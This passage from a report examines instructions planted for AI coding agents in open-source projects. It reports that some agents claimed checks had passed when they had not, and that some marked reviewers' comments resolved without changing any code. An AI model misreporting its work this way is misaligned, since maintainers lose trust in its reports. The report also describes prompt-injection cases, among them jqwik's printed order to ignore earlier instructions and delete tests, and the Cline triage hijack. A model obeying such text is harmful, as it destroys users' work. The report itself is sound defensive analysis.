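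The offer was a trick, because the maintainer actually gives priority to pull requests without the emoji. An agent that accepted the offer therefore gave its own pull request lower priority.

The 21 identical marks in one day are good evidence that the list was getting a lot of automated pull requests, since they are hard to explain unless agents were reading the guide. They are a less reliable measure of what percentage of pull requests were automated. A person who read the note could have added the emoji in the hope of a quick merge, and an agent that never opened the guide would have left it out. The count also covers only one day, and one person's agent could have sent several of the 21. The emoji doesn't show that a pull request was bad or that nobody had checked it. The post's only evidence about quality is the maintainer's impressions. Some agents claimed that checks had passed when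 they hadn't, but at least one signed up for the required service and set up a test build there.

The percentage can't be applied to open source in general either. An entry on a popular list is free publicity and takes very little text, so people send agents to get entries on such lists. The maintainer says the problem is worse there than in other projects. *Open source maintenance, new contributors, and AI agents* (Colas, 2025) describes a more ordinary project, the website-management software Wagtail, where one in every two or three pull requests from new contributors seemed to come from a bot. That was only two or three a week, and the estimate was an impression rather than a count.

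If the guess of 29 automated pull requests is right, about 72% of them followed the note. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, models followed planted instructions 1.6% of the time. The gap isn't very surprising, because this note's request was harmless, came with an offer of help with the agent's task, and was in the file where an agent should look for a project's rules.

### Notes to other people's agents

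Strangers plant text to steer maintainers' agents, as someone did at Cline, but maintainers also do this to agents from outside their projects. The same project can be both a target and a source of planted text. zmNinjaNg's *Agent development model*, for example, lists an agent that triages issues alongside the rules and checks that outside contributions have to pass.

Maintainers' notes have four main aims: to guide an agent, to detect it, to refuse its work or to sabotage it.

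Notes that guide AI agents cause the least argument. The developers of systemd, which manages services on most major Linux distributions, use an *AGENTS.md* file to tell agents to use the project's own build commands and disclose AI help in each change's description. OpenStack's *Agentic Coding* limits such a file to facts that an agent would struggle to find elsewhere and that would probably prevent a mistake, and it requires maintainers to prune the file when it approaches 100 lines. In Drupal's *Introduce LLM guardrails to nudge Canvas contributors' AI use towards higher quality*, a maintainer argues that the project should accept that contributors use AI and try to improve the results.

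Notes meant to detect agents get them to mark their own work, as the emoji did. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) quotes a similar offer from Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems, which promises "expedited processing" to agents that identify themselves in a pull request's title. Hora and Robbes treat the offer as a disclosure rule, and it may be sincere, but an agent cannot tell it apart from the trick on the awesome-mcp-servers list.

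*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes notes that two large Linux projects had added by September 2026 to detect bots. NetworkManager's note tells any bot that writes to the project to include a rare word for a book thief, and an automated check searches every submission for it. People discussing network software have almost no reason to use the word. The organisers of ICML caught their referees in much the same way.

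The systemd developers require any agent that changes the code to add a line at the top of the README, which the human contributor must delete by hand to confirm that they have reviewed the work. If the line is still there, probably nobody has reviewed the change. The check is part of systemd 262, released on September 22 (Whittaker, 2026, *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements*).

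Both notes will mostly catch careless contributors. Churchill thinks an agent must either mark its work or break the project's rules, but a maintainer can't see that an agent has broken a rule by leaving a word out. A contributor who knows about the word can remove it in seconds, and a missing line in systemd's README shows only that a person or a program deleted it. Catching careless contributors may be enough, because neither project bans AI and both projects' maintainers want to stop people from sending in code they haven't read.

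Some developers dislike the idea. In *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025), a proposal to the Bitcoin Core project, one contributor objected that a language model is just a tool and that crediting it would be as odd as crediting a code editor. Another called a mark for detecting AI use clever but agreed the project shouldn't add one.

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling chatbots, has an *AGENTS.md* file that tells agents not to submit issues or pull requests themselves. Agents may draft the text, but a person has to review and submit it. The maintainers can't easily measure how well this works, because agents that obey leave no trace and those that disobey may look like any other contributor.

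### The line in jqwik's test output

On May 25, 2026, Johannes Link, who maintains the Java testing tool jqwik, released a version hostile to coding agents. Whenever it ran tests, it printed an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. People write those tests for their own projects, so an agent that obeyed would have destroyed some of its user's work.

*protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that the line disappears at once from a terminal that a person is watching but remains in saved output, including the text a coding agent reads when its user asks it to fix a failing test. The user guide now describes hiding the line as a courtesy to human readers. The people using agents most needed to see this message, though hiding a harmless one would make sense.

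Link considers generative AI unethical and had argued on his blog in November 2025 that a project is entitled to oppose it. He called the line "openly communicated resistance". It was partly open, since anyone could read the source code and see from the function's name that it printed a message for coding agents. The release notes also strongly discouraged using the new version with such agents.

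But they did not mention the printed line. A user found it two days after the release, when an automated tool proposed the update. A comment on OSnews quotes the main objections from the project's issue tracker, which were that Link had chosen a destructive instruction, deliberately hidden it from people and disclosed his policy but not the method. Some commenters elsewhere blamed developers who let an agent act on any text it reads. Those developers may well be careless, but Link wrote the line specifically for agents like that.

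The user who found the line then removed jqwik from their project, and a maintainer of a PostgreSQL database driver said he would look for another testing tool. The discussion closed after an explanation was added to the user guide, and the line stayed. Snyk lists only version 1.10.0 as affected and mentions a later version, 1.10.1, so Link may have changed the line since.

This was a real attempt to make agents delete files, but none of these accounts identifies anyone who lost work. Snyk said the impact looked limited and that at least one major agent had refused to act. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* says Anthropic's Claude Code flagged the line.

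Open-source developers have used their packages for protest before. In January 2022, infinite loops replaced the working code of two JavaScript packages, colors and faker. Two months later, the package node-ipc began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian addresses. Other packages only displayed anti-war messages. According to the blog post on jqwik, it is closest to this last group because it only prints text, but it is probably the first protest of this kind aimed at a program. Link's motive resembles that of the website owners who fill their pages with nonsense orders to spoil them for AI companies, but jqwik's users had chosen to install his software and trusted it.

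Security tools would probably have missed the line. Scanners look for signs such as network connections, changes to files and disguised code, but this was one sentence of ordinary text. The package would also have passed a check of its origin, since the real maintainer had published it in the normal way.

### Planted text and poor contributions

Low-quality AI contributions are a separate problem from planted text, and a much more common one. Nakibly and Babo's 43 hidden attacks were spread over a year, while one list received 21 marked pull requests in a single day. Hora and Robbes cite earlier research showing that many projects now receive more AI-assisted contributions than they can review.

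A poor contribution mainly wastes maintainers' time and tries their patience. The awesome-mcp-servers maintainer calls it "incredibly demotivating" to write careful feedback and then realise that the recipient is a bot that will never act on it. Real beginners also become harder to help, because their first attempts can look like a bot's. Planted text seldom causes this kind of daily work, but it can do serious damage if it succeeds even once, as Cline found.

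Poor contributions can also make planted text more dangerous, because an overloaded maintainer has more reason to rely on a triage agent. Maintainers also plant some text themselves, such as detecting notes, to cope with poor contributions.

Defending against planted text adds work for maintainers who use agents. They have to review text they could once skim, including changes to instruction files and the output of their software's components. *protestware for coding agents* points out that error messages, warnings about outdated features, package descriptions and comments in copied code can all reach an agent. Nobody can read all of this closely. The jqwik line arrived in an update to a component that projects use only for testing, and most projects spend their review time elsewhere.

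Another defence is to switch off automation, as Cline did with its triage agent, but maintainers then have to do that work themselves. Some maintainers also switch off automation for reasons other than security. The developers of AutoGPT, an open-source AI agent, turned off comments from an agent that explained why automated checks had failed, because checks failed so often that the explanations became noise. The first version of that agent had also required them to keep a powerful credential in an automated workflow, the kind of setup that an attacker could exploit with planted text.

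Some projects limit pull requests from outsiders. Hora and Robbes found projects that close them automatically, accept them only from people the maintainers have already approved, or cap the number per person. A few, including Lazygit and PocketBase, no longer take them at all. Even a project that welcomes AI can receive more pull requests than it can handle. OpenClaw, which Hora and Robbes cite as an example of a per-person cap, calls AI-written pull requests "first-class citizens" in its policy.

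These limits help more with poor contributions than with planted text. Closing pull requests would leave open the issue tracker, where Nakibly and Babo found most of the attacks. A project can let only its collaborators open issues, which would have kept out the stranger at Cline, but then ordinary users can't report bugs there. The developers of the SQLite database accept bug reports but no outside code, so they would still need to be careful about letting an agent read the reports. Hora and Robbes warn that restrictions may get in the way of legitimate contributors. Colas already finds it hard to attract new people to Wagtail and keep them.

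### Whether to let agents in

GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, from August 2026, argues for welcoming agents and giving them clear instructions. It is based on a May interview with Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at AutoGPT. The project then had about 150 open pull requests, many of them written by agents. Tindle sees these contributions as a bargain because somebody else pays for the computing.

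AutoGPT's developers first tried better guides and a wiki, which made no difference because agents didn't look for them. They then put instruction files in the folders where the agents were working and added skills, which an agent loads when a task matches their description. For example, the form for a new pull request asks for a test plan, and its wording prompts the agent to load a testing skill. The agent then starts the application and tries out the change, although it had only set out to complete the form.

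Other rules deal with particular bad habits. Some agents marked reviewers' comments as resolved without changing any code, so an agent must now link to the change that fixed the problem. Tests must cover 80% of the backend code before anyone opens a pull request. Tindle says the project now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, but it does get working code that doesn't fit its plans.

The rules also help Tindle recognise people. AutoGPT's developers warned agents that they would close any pull request that ignored the form, and the agents complied before anyone had to run the tool built to enforce this. When a contributor doesn't follow the form, Tindle assumes that it is probably a person and tries to be kinder. On the awesome-mcp-servers list, too, following instructions exactly had become a sign of a machine. AutoGPT's developers welcome agents but still want a human involved.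 They also require contributors to sign a legal agreement through a web browser, which agents are still bad at doing.

AutoGPT's experience may be hard for others to repeat. GitHub gives no figures for the quality of pull requests before and after the changes, and it sells Copilot, one of the agents the article discusses. AutoGPT has professional engineers and is on its third version of the instructions. The first version had too many files, which distracted agents from the ones that mattered. AutoGPT's most thorough testing system runs eight agents on a pull request and costs so much that the developers use it only for very small or very large changes. A volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings may not be able to do any of this.

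The testing instructions also carry a security risk that GitHub doesn't discuss. They work because a contributor's agent follows a project's files when choosing what to install and run, although it asks permission before installing the browser tool. Attackers rely on the same behavior when they put malicious steps in a README.

The developers of the Zig programming language don't accept AI-written contributions, and their reason would apply even if agents wrote perfect code. According to Simon Willison's summary, quoted on hidde.blog, time spent reviewing a newcomer's work is partly an investment in a person who may become a trusted member of the team. If a model did the work, the project gets the code but no new contributor. Tindle partly agrees about the burden on maintainers. He thinks a maintainer can reasonably close a pull request and write the fix instead, because whoever merges a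 change has to look after it indefinitely. He suggests crediting the original contributor where that makes sense.

Hora and Robbes looked at 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found that 118 had rules on AI contributions.

| Position on AI help | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 60 (51%) | uv, a Python tool, supports AI help but bans autonomous agents |
| Permitted | 32 (27%) | Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, requires disclosure and promises no penalty |
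| Discouraged | 26 (22%) | Immich, a photo manager, asks people not to send AI-written pull requests because they need too much back-and-forth |

These percentages cover only projects with a written policy, and the search found no policy in the other 882. They are also based on rules, so they don't measure how much AI-written code each project accepts or whether contributors follow the rules.

Many of the projects that accept AI help won't accept an agent working alone, so the split is less sharp than it looks. Of the 118 policies, 88 (74%) require a person to take responsibility for the work. Under Scientific Python's model policy, for example, a contributor may use AI after a maintainer has agreed to the proposed change, but must review every line, be able to explain it and answer reviewers' comments personally. The policy excludes pull requests from fully autonomous agents. Such a rule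 addresses Tindle's worry about unsuitable changes and part of Zig's concern about people, but maintainers still have to find out whether a person actually reviewed the work.

Maintainers agree less about disclosure. Hora and Robbes report that 60 of the 118 policies require it, though that count includes Electron's, which only encourages it. Four policies say that contributors needn't disclose AI use, and the developers of the ClickHouse database compare AI to a keyboard. Other policies ask for disclosure only when AI did a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work, without saying how much that is. Scientific Python's model policy suggests crediting AI with a tag taken from the Linux kernel project. The kernel's developers stopped requiring their AI tag in October 2026, according to Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026).

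## How platforms find, judge and remove planted text

The maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers could decide alone what belonged on one list, but GitHub, npm, PyPI, Wikipedia and Google have to judge text from millions of people. They often can't do this from the wording alone. An order to ignore earlier instructions might be an attack on a triage agent, a joke on a personal website, part of a notice against AI training or an example in a security course.

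When Google searched the web for well-known prompt-injection phrases, most of what it found was educational. Its researchers therefore used the phrase search only to pick out candidate pages. A Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

### Why most alarms are false

One stage of checking isn't enough, as an example with invented accuracy figures shows. Suppose a platform checks a million pages and eight contain planted orders, about the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. Its detector catches 90% of the affected pages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It will find about seven of the eight but also flag about 1,000 clean pages, so under 1% of the pages it flags will contain planted orders. Few detectors would do better on a single page, but most of the flags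 are wrong because clean pages outnumber affected ones by 125,000 to one.

A second check needs to look only at the flagged pages. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms.

| Method | Affected pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 7.2 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| With a second check that clears 90% of false alarms | 6.5 | 100 | 6% |
| With a second check that clears 99% of false alarms | 6.5 | 10 | 39% |

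With the better second check, a person would have to read about 16 pages per million instead of about 1,007. If each of those pages takes a minute, screening 1.2 billion pages would require 330 hours of reading instead of 20,000.

The 99% figure is optimistic if both checks tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a tutorial that quotes a planted order will match a phrase search and may also look suspicious to a language model. If the second check uses a language model, attackers can also write text to mislead it, as the developer of the fake ESLint add-on tried to do.

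The share of detections that are correct varies widely. People confirmed only about 3% of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo's classifier reported on GitHub. In Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search, almost half of the matching pages contained a real instruction, because the search wrongly matched only about nine clean pages per million. It achieved that low error rate only by looking for familiar wordings.

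Package registries have an easier task because malware is much more common there. GitHub, which owns npm, reported in April 2026 that people publish over 30,000 packages on npm a day, hundreds of which contain malicious code. If 300 did, the imaginary detector would catch 270 and wrongly flag about 30 honest packages, so nine in ten alarms would be right. But GitHub calculated that a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. At that time, a person confirmed every detection before GitHub acted.

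Since July 2026, npm has scanned packages before anyone can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) explains that the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, holds it for human review or blocks it. Publishers may be able to appeal a block.

Scanners can mistake security tools for malware, so npm now requires developers to declare these tools and include a file explaining their legitimate use. The declaration doesn't guarantee publication, and developers can't later remove it without a review. npm says the file is for its staff to read. If an AI system also reads it, the file will be an obvious place for planted text, because it is meant to persuade a reviewer that suspicious code is harmless.

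### What the rules cover

The main rules for GitHub (Acceptable Use Policies), npm (Open-Source Terms) and PyPI (Acceptable Use Policy) don't mention text aimed at AI systems. npm last revised its terms in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but only answers in Google Search.

| Platform | Closest rules | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | No phishing, fraud, fake engagement, attempts at unauthorised access or support for active attacks | Yes |
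| npm | No malicious code; staff may delete any package or README they find unacceptable | Possible if the scanner blocks a package |
| PyPI | No malware, even for research; no disguising what code does | No |
| Google Search | No manipulating rankings or AI answers; no hidden text meant to manipulate search engines | For some penalties |

Existing rules cover many attacks. The issue title planted on Cline's tracker was an attempt to gain unauthorised access, which GitHub forbids. GitHub exempts activity in bug bounty programs only if it affects nobody except the organisation that authorised it. The issues with instructions for agents to follow an account and promote its projects look like fake engagement.

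Other cases fit the platforms' rules less well. npm bans "malicious computer code", but a sentence that persuades an agent to run a command isn't obviously code. npm's staff could still remove it under their general power to delete unacceptable content. If a Python developer copied the idea of the jqwik line, it would be a hard case for PyPI, which bans techniques that hide what a program does. The line disappeared from a terminal, but anyone could read the code that printed it.

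The same text may also be acceptable on one platform and not on another. GitHub allows people to post research on malware and security flaws, assumes they mean well, and restricts such material only in rare cases of widespread abuse. It recommends a clear warning but doesn't require one. PyPI bans malware even when posted for research, because people use the registry to install and run code. The difference makes sense, because an agent that installs a package may run it before anyone reads a warning.

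False claims that contain no instructions for AI readers fall under rules on deception. GitHub considers context, such as disclaimers and links to credible sources, and generally allows parody and satire. It would probably allow a page like Germain's hot-dog ranking, although a chatbot might repeat the joke without the context.

### Google's spam rules and Wikipedia's editors

Google added the wording about AI answers on May 15, 2026, according to PPC Land. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The wording wouldn't clearly cover a page that tells a coding agent to delete files, since that isn't an attempt to manipulate Search. However, Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects.

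Google began enforcing the policy through a spam update in June. Search Engine Journal doubts that enforcement will be easy, citing a Cornell Tech paper in which a single planted comment changed what an AI system recommended. If Google demoted the page with the comment, it would also punish the forum and everyone else who had posted there. Google's rule against borrowing another site's reputation exempts ordinary comment sections and press release services, so the paid release about the "bestselling" book might escape it, although other rules could apply.

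Most Wikipedia edits appear immediately, and volunteers review them later with the help of automated filters, although newcomers' edits to some contested pages wait for approval. The volunteers mainly check whether a reliable source supports a statement, which they can do without knowing whether the author meant to mislead people or chatbots.

Administrators can also blacklist a website, and the software then rejects any edit that adds a link to it. This could stop new links to the Pravda sites, but not an edit that repeats their claims and cites another site that copied them.

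### Limiting what agents read and do

A platform doesn't have to recognise every attack if it controls what reaches an agent. GitHub (2025) began warning people about files with hidden Unicode characters, which can cause text to be read differently by a program than by a person, "especially by AI". The file stays in place, and people have to decide whether the characters belong there.

GitHub removes hidden comments from issues before its Copilot cloud agent reads them. It also withholds comments by anyone who lacks permission to change the project, and only people with that permission can start the agent. Visible text in a stranger's issue can still reach the agent if a project member assigns the issue to it. "Comment and Control" also reports getting a hidden comment through to a Copilot agent, so the filter must have been missing or incomplete at the time.

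In June 2026 GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing the storage they share with other workflows. That kind of route probably led from Cline's triage agent to its publishing credentials. The next major version of npm's software will stop packages from running scripts during installation unless the user approves them. Both the altered Cline package and the fake ESLint add-on relied on such scripts.

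These changes limit the damage however an attacker words the text, so they are more dependable than a filter. They do nothing to prevent false claims in AI answers, which can do harm even when the AI has no special permissions.

### How quickly registries act

PyPI (2025) handled more than 2,000 malware reports in a year, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days.

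PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives exact times for what happened after attackers added code to steal passwords and keys to two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI doesn't mention planted text in either case, but both resemble Cline's because the attackers used stolen credentials to publish bad versions of trusted software.

| Case | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
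| Telnyx | Upload to quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Cline | Altered version to clean version | Almost 8 hours |
| Fake ESLint add-on | First detection to GitHub's own malware record | More than 21 months |

Cline's time isn't strictly comparable with PyPI's, because it runs until the company's new release, not until the registry acted. A package's popularity can also matter more than the delay. The bad LiteLLM versions had over 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours, about 30 times as many as the altered Cline package had in eight hours.

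PyPI automatically quarantined the Telnyx package based on reports from people it trusts. This still took almost two hours from the first report, compared with 72 minutes for LiteLLM, which 13 users had reported. Automatic quarantine can't help much until enough trusted people have noticed the problem.

Of the four packages, only the ESLint add-on is known to have contained text for AI readers, and it stayed available by far the longest. The Hacker News found it still available in December 2025, and OSV added GitHub's malware record on December 2. Koi commented that detecting malware achieves little if no one removes it.

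According to npm, its staff respond to a valid report by removing the package, publishing a placeholder under the same name and issuing an advisory. Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2@0.0.1-security vulnerabilities* refers to the kind of version number npm uses for placeholders, so npm has probably since removed the malware. The first detection flagged the package for contacting a suspicious address, and nobody acted on it, so the planted line doesn't explain the long delay.

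Users can protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has by default waited until a routine release is three days old before proposing it, though it still proposes security fixes immediately. Three days would have been long enough in the LiteLLM, Telnyx and Cline cases, but not for the ESLint add-on. The delay helps only if someone examines new releases during it. If every user waited, there would be fewer early reports like the 13 about LiteLLM, and detection would depend more on scanners.

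No comparable removal times exist for planted text in issues or on web pages, but many of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues found had carried an instruction for at least a year.

### Small rewards and no advisories

Companies also have to decide whom to tell when a researcher shows that planted text can hijack one of their products. After "Comment and Control", Anthropic paid a reward of $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337, according to SecurityWeek. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the catalogue number that security teams use to track a known flaw. As a result, people running older versions had no routine way to learn they were at risk.

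GitHub said the problem was a known limitation of the design. The coverage gives no explanation from Anthropic or Google. A commentary reposted by ThreatCluster complains that AI companies often dismiss such flaws as "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk".

GitHub has a point. A CVE usually identifies the versions with a flaw and the version that fixes it, and no version of a language model is immune to planted text. But Anthropic and Google had both changed their agents, so they had an update to recommend. An advisory could also have included advice to maintainers to keep secrets away from these agents, which would have helped even without a complete fix.

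eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes later flaws that let a single malicious issue take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released protections, and this time Anthropic assigned a CVE, so practice may be changing.

Publicity can also make a company act. Cline removed its triage workflow only after Khan published his findings. But publishing details is risky because attackers can read them too.

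### Notices that refuse AI readers

Some people write instructions to AI systems to opt out of AI use, and platforms may find these the hardest to judge. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of instructions that forbid AI training or the reuse of personal details. A filter that removed every instruction to an AI system would remove these too.

Publishers who post such notices argue that they have the right to decide who uses their work, and that a notice to machines has to be where machines will read it. Johannes Link made a similar argument for open-source projects before he added the hostile line to jqwik.

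People who run AI systems object mainly to notices that do more than refuse access. A hidden order to print nonsense or delete files harms whoever is using the AI system, who may never have scraped anything. Google's researchers similarly distinguished the many sites that simply tell AI systems not to crawl them from the "more insidious" one that lures them to an endless page.

Platforms could reasonably judge a notice by whether it only withholds the publisher's own text. A publisher who writes "Don't train on this page" passes this test by only asking an AI company to leave the text alone, but an order to delete a user's tests fails because obeying it would destroy something that doesn't belong to the publisher. If a publisher forbids training and then demands nonsense output, only the first instruction passes.

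Even a plain refusal can affect people the publisher didn't have in mind, such as a blind person whose assistant reads pages aloud. Google's rule against hidden text exempts text meant for screen readers, which also read pages aloud. A notice that refuses only a specific use, such as training, would still let that person's assistant read the page.

Platforms also refuse some automated readers through their terms of use. npm forbids crawling its website but lets people copy registry data through its public interfaces. GitHub allows researchers to scrape public, non-personal information only if their publications are open access. These rules apply to the people who run the software, so they don't depend on a model obeying a sentence it reads.

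The law is clearest on notices that simply refuse permission to use a work. A 2019 EU copyright directive lets publishers reserve their work from commercial text and data mining, and mentions machine-readable notices as a way to do this online. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, which compiles data for training AI. The court suggested that a reservation in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, but decided the case on other grounds. In December 2025 an appeal court also ruled for LAION, and found that the reservation was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the photograph.

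No court is known to have ruled on whether a publisher may plant instructions that make an AI system misbehave, or on who is liable if an agent follows them. Laws against computer misuse could apply to an instruction to delete files. But a prosecutor would have to show that the publisher was responsible for the damage, even though the publisher only published text and another person's agent fetched it and ran the command.

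## Provenance: proving where text came from

Anyone judging a suspicious line of text, such as a platform operator or agent builder, would like to know who wrote it. Provenance is a checkable record of who produced a piece of content and how. Package registries have made the most progress with it because they have a fairly simple claim to prove, namely that a package came from the project whose name it carries.

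### Signatures and attestations

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The author keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the exact contents of a file. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature came from the private key and that the file hasn't changed since, even by one letter. The check can't show that the contents are true or harmless, or that the person who signed the file hadn't stolen the private key.

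A build attestation is a signed statement that names the source repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow used to build a package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that on npm and PyPI the workflow signs with a short-lived certificate tied to its own identity, so maintainers don't have to guard a signing key for years. According to Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, attestations also helped investigators work out what had happened when attackers compromised the Python project Ultralytics.

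An attestation doesn't prove that a package matches the public code. To check this, someone has to rebuild the package from that code and compare the result with the published version. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried this automatically for 34,005 packages from four registries. For packages without attestations, they completed 49% to 75% of the rebuilds, depending on the registry, and 53% to 87% of the completed rebuilds matched. The mismatches they examined mostly had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Using the details recorded in attestations raised the share of packages they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points.

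### Trusted publishing

A project that publishes automatically has traditionally stored a token, which works like a password, and anyone who copies the token can publish too. With trusted publishing, a maintainer instead tells the registry which workflow may publish the package. Each time that workflow runs, it proves its identity and uses a credential that soon expires, so there is no long-lived token to steal. npm made the method generally available in July 2025, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

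Naming a trusted workflow doesn't automatically stop everyone else from publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warns in an undated guide that people with direct access to a package may still be able to publish with tokens, and that someone who takes over a maintainer's account can switch trusted publishing off. Some maintainers also had a practical reason to keep a token. npm now allows ten trusted configurations per package, but until September 2026 it allowed only one. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that this was awkward for projects that used separate workflows for test versions and ordinary releases.

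| Registry | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI, 2025 | Uploads through trusted publishing | Over 20% |
| PyPI, 2025 | Uploads with an attestation | 17% |
| npm, 2026 | Popular, regularly updated packages with signed provenance | 51.4% |
| npm, 2026 | Randomly chosen, regularly updated packages with signed provenance | 25.9% |
| npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, 2026 | Packages whose latest version has an attestation | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |

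The PyPI figures come from PyPI, which also reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing. The npm figures are from Santos-Grueiro, and the last row is from Solarin and colleagues. The npm figures look much higher mainly because they leave out packages with fewer than four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years. Adoption is highest among the most used packages, but about half of those still have no signed provenance.

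### What it would have blocked at Cline

Whoever published the altered Cline package used a long-lived npm token that the company had meant to cancel eight days earlier. Cline now publishes to npm only from its own GitHub workflow, and each release has an attestation that links it to a particular run and version of the code. If Cline had used this method from the start, it would have had no such token for anyone to copy or for the company to leave active by mistake, and the February 17 attempt to publish would have failed.

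Trusted publishing at Cline would have forced the thief to act while the publishing workflow was running, instead of keeping a token for later, but an intruder might still have succeeded. The likely route through Cline's shared storage gave control of the nightly publishing workflow, and a registry that accepts packages from a workflow will also accept them from an intruder who controls it. getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* describes two attacks of this kind. In May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, all with valid attestations. In June, another attack affected 32 Red Hat packages. This account is from a vendor's blog, but Santos-Grueiro also found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted workflows.

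npm has since added a safeguard against hijacked workflows. With staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Since September 3, newly configured trusted workflows can by default only submit versions for approval, according to npm's documentation, though maintainers can also allow direct publishing. Approval would stop an attack like TanStack's unless a maintainer approved the bad version without looking closely.

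None of this would have affected the issue title that probably started the attack on Cline. A stranger wrote it from their own GitHub account, so a signature on it would have been valid. The account's name imitated GitHub's automation, and checking its origin could have exposed that. But Cline had set its triage agent to respond to anybody, so the attacker didn't need the disguise.

People who install packages can check provenance too. pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has an optional setting that refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 past incidents involving stolen credentials. The rule blocked 17, all from the five incidents in which earlier versions of the package already had such evidence. It probably wouldn't have helped Cline's users, because Cline seems to have added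 attestations only after the attack.

The setting also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One genuine security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of these failures. By comparison, waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases without checking their origin.

### Credentials for prose

The best-known standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its Content Credentials are signed records of who or what made a file and how it was edited. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, extended Content Credentials to plain text. Version 2.4 covers plain text, structured text such as source code, and web pages, according to Encypher's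 *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text*. Encypher wrote the text specification and sells related services.

Publishers have been slower to use credentials for prose. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, lists organisations that were using credentials in July in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). France Télévisions signs its daily news videos, LinkedIn shows credentials on images and videos, and TikTok uses them to label AI-generated uploads. The list doesn't mention any publisher that signs its articles. IPTC signs the images in its own blog posts.

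A signed article would help an AI reader only if the credential reached it. IPTC explains that the credential data is designed to be removable because many ordinary tools strip it out. Text extraction would probably discard a credential stored in a page's code. C2PA's method for plain text puts the credential in invisible characters, so it can be copied along with the words. But planted text can use invisible characters too, and a filter that removed them all would also remove the credentials.

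A credential that does arrive may not be the original. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that an attacker can strip a credential and attach another with different claims. Even a genuine credential is not evidence of honesty. C2PA (2025) explains that credentials don't show whether the provenance data itself is true. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers but, according to its *Media Provenance*, vouches only for their identity.

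Most websites already prove which domain sent a page, through the certificate behind the secure connection. The certificate doesn't show who wrote each part of the page, so a stranger's comment gets the same proof as the article above it. The proof is also lost when somebody copies the text elsewhere.

Some proposals mark content for AI systems. The llms.txt files that Common Crawl counted are the most visible example, and the Content Credentials website has one. These files don't have to be signed, so an AI reader can only infer that one is official from its location on the site. Another proposal, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets publishers attach a statement about whether AI companies may train on their work. According to IPTC, the European Commission was assessing this and other ways to opt out, and expected to publish a final list in late 2026. C2PA clarified in January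 that its own specification contains no such standard statement. Neither proposal would help an agent recognise an instruction planted in the middle of a page.

### Labels of origin inside an agent

An agent's software can usually distinguish its user's text from text on a web page, even without signatures. But the model may confuse the two once they are in one sequence, as Ye and colleagues showed. Developers can therefore keep the source labels in a separate program that controls the agent's actions. That program can let text from strangers inform an answer but not trigger an action. The block in Saxton's home system is a crude version of this rule.

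CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the idea to individual pieces of data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works, with an example in which an assistant looks up Bob's email address in a team's messages and sends him a note about a meeting.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to read the messages, find the address and send the note.
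2. An ordinary program, called the interpreter, carries out this plan and operates the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
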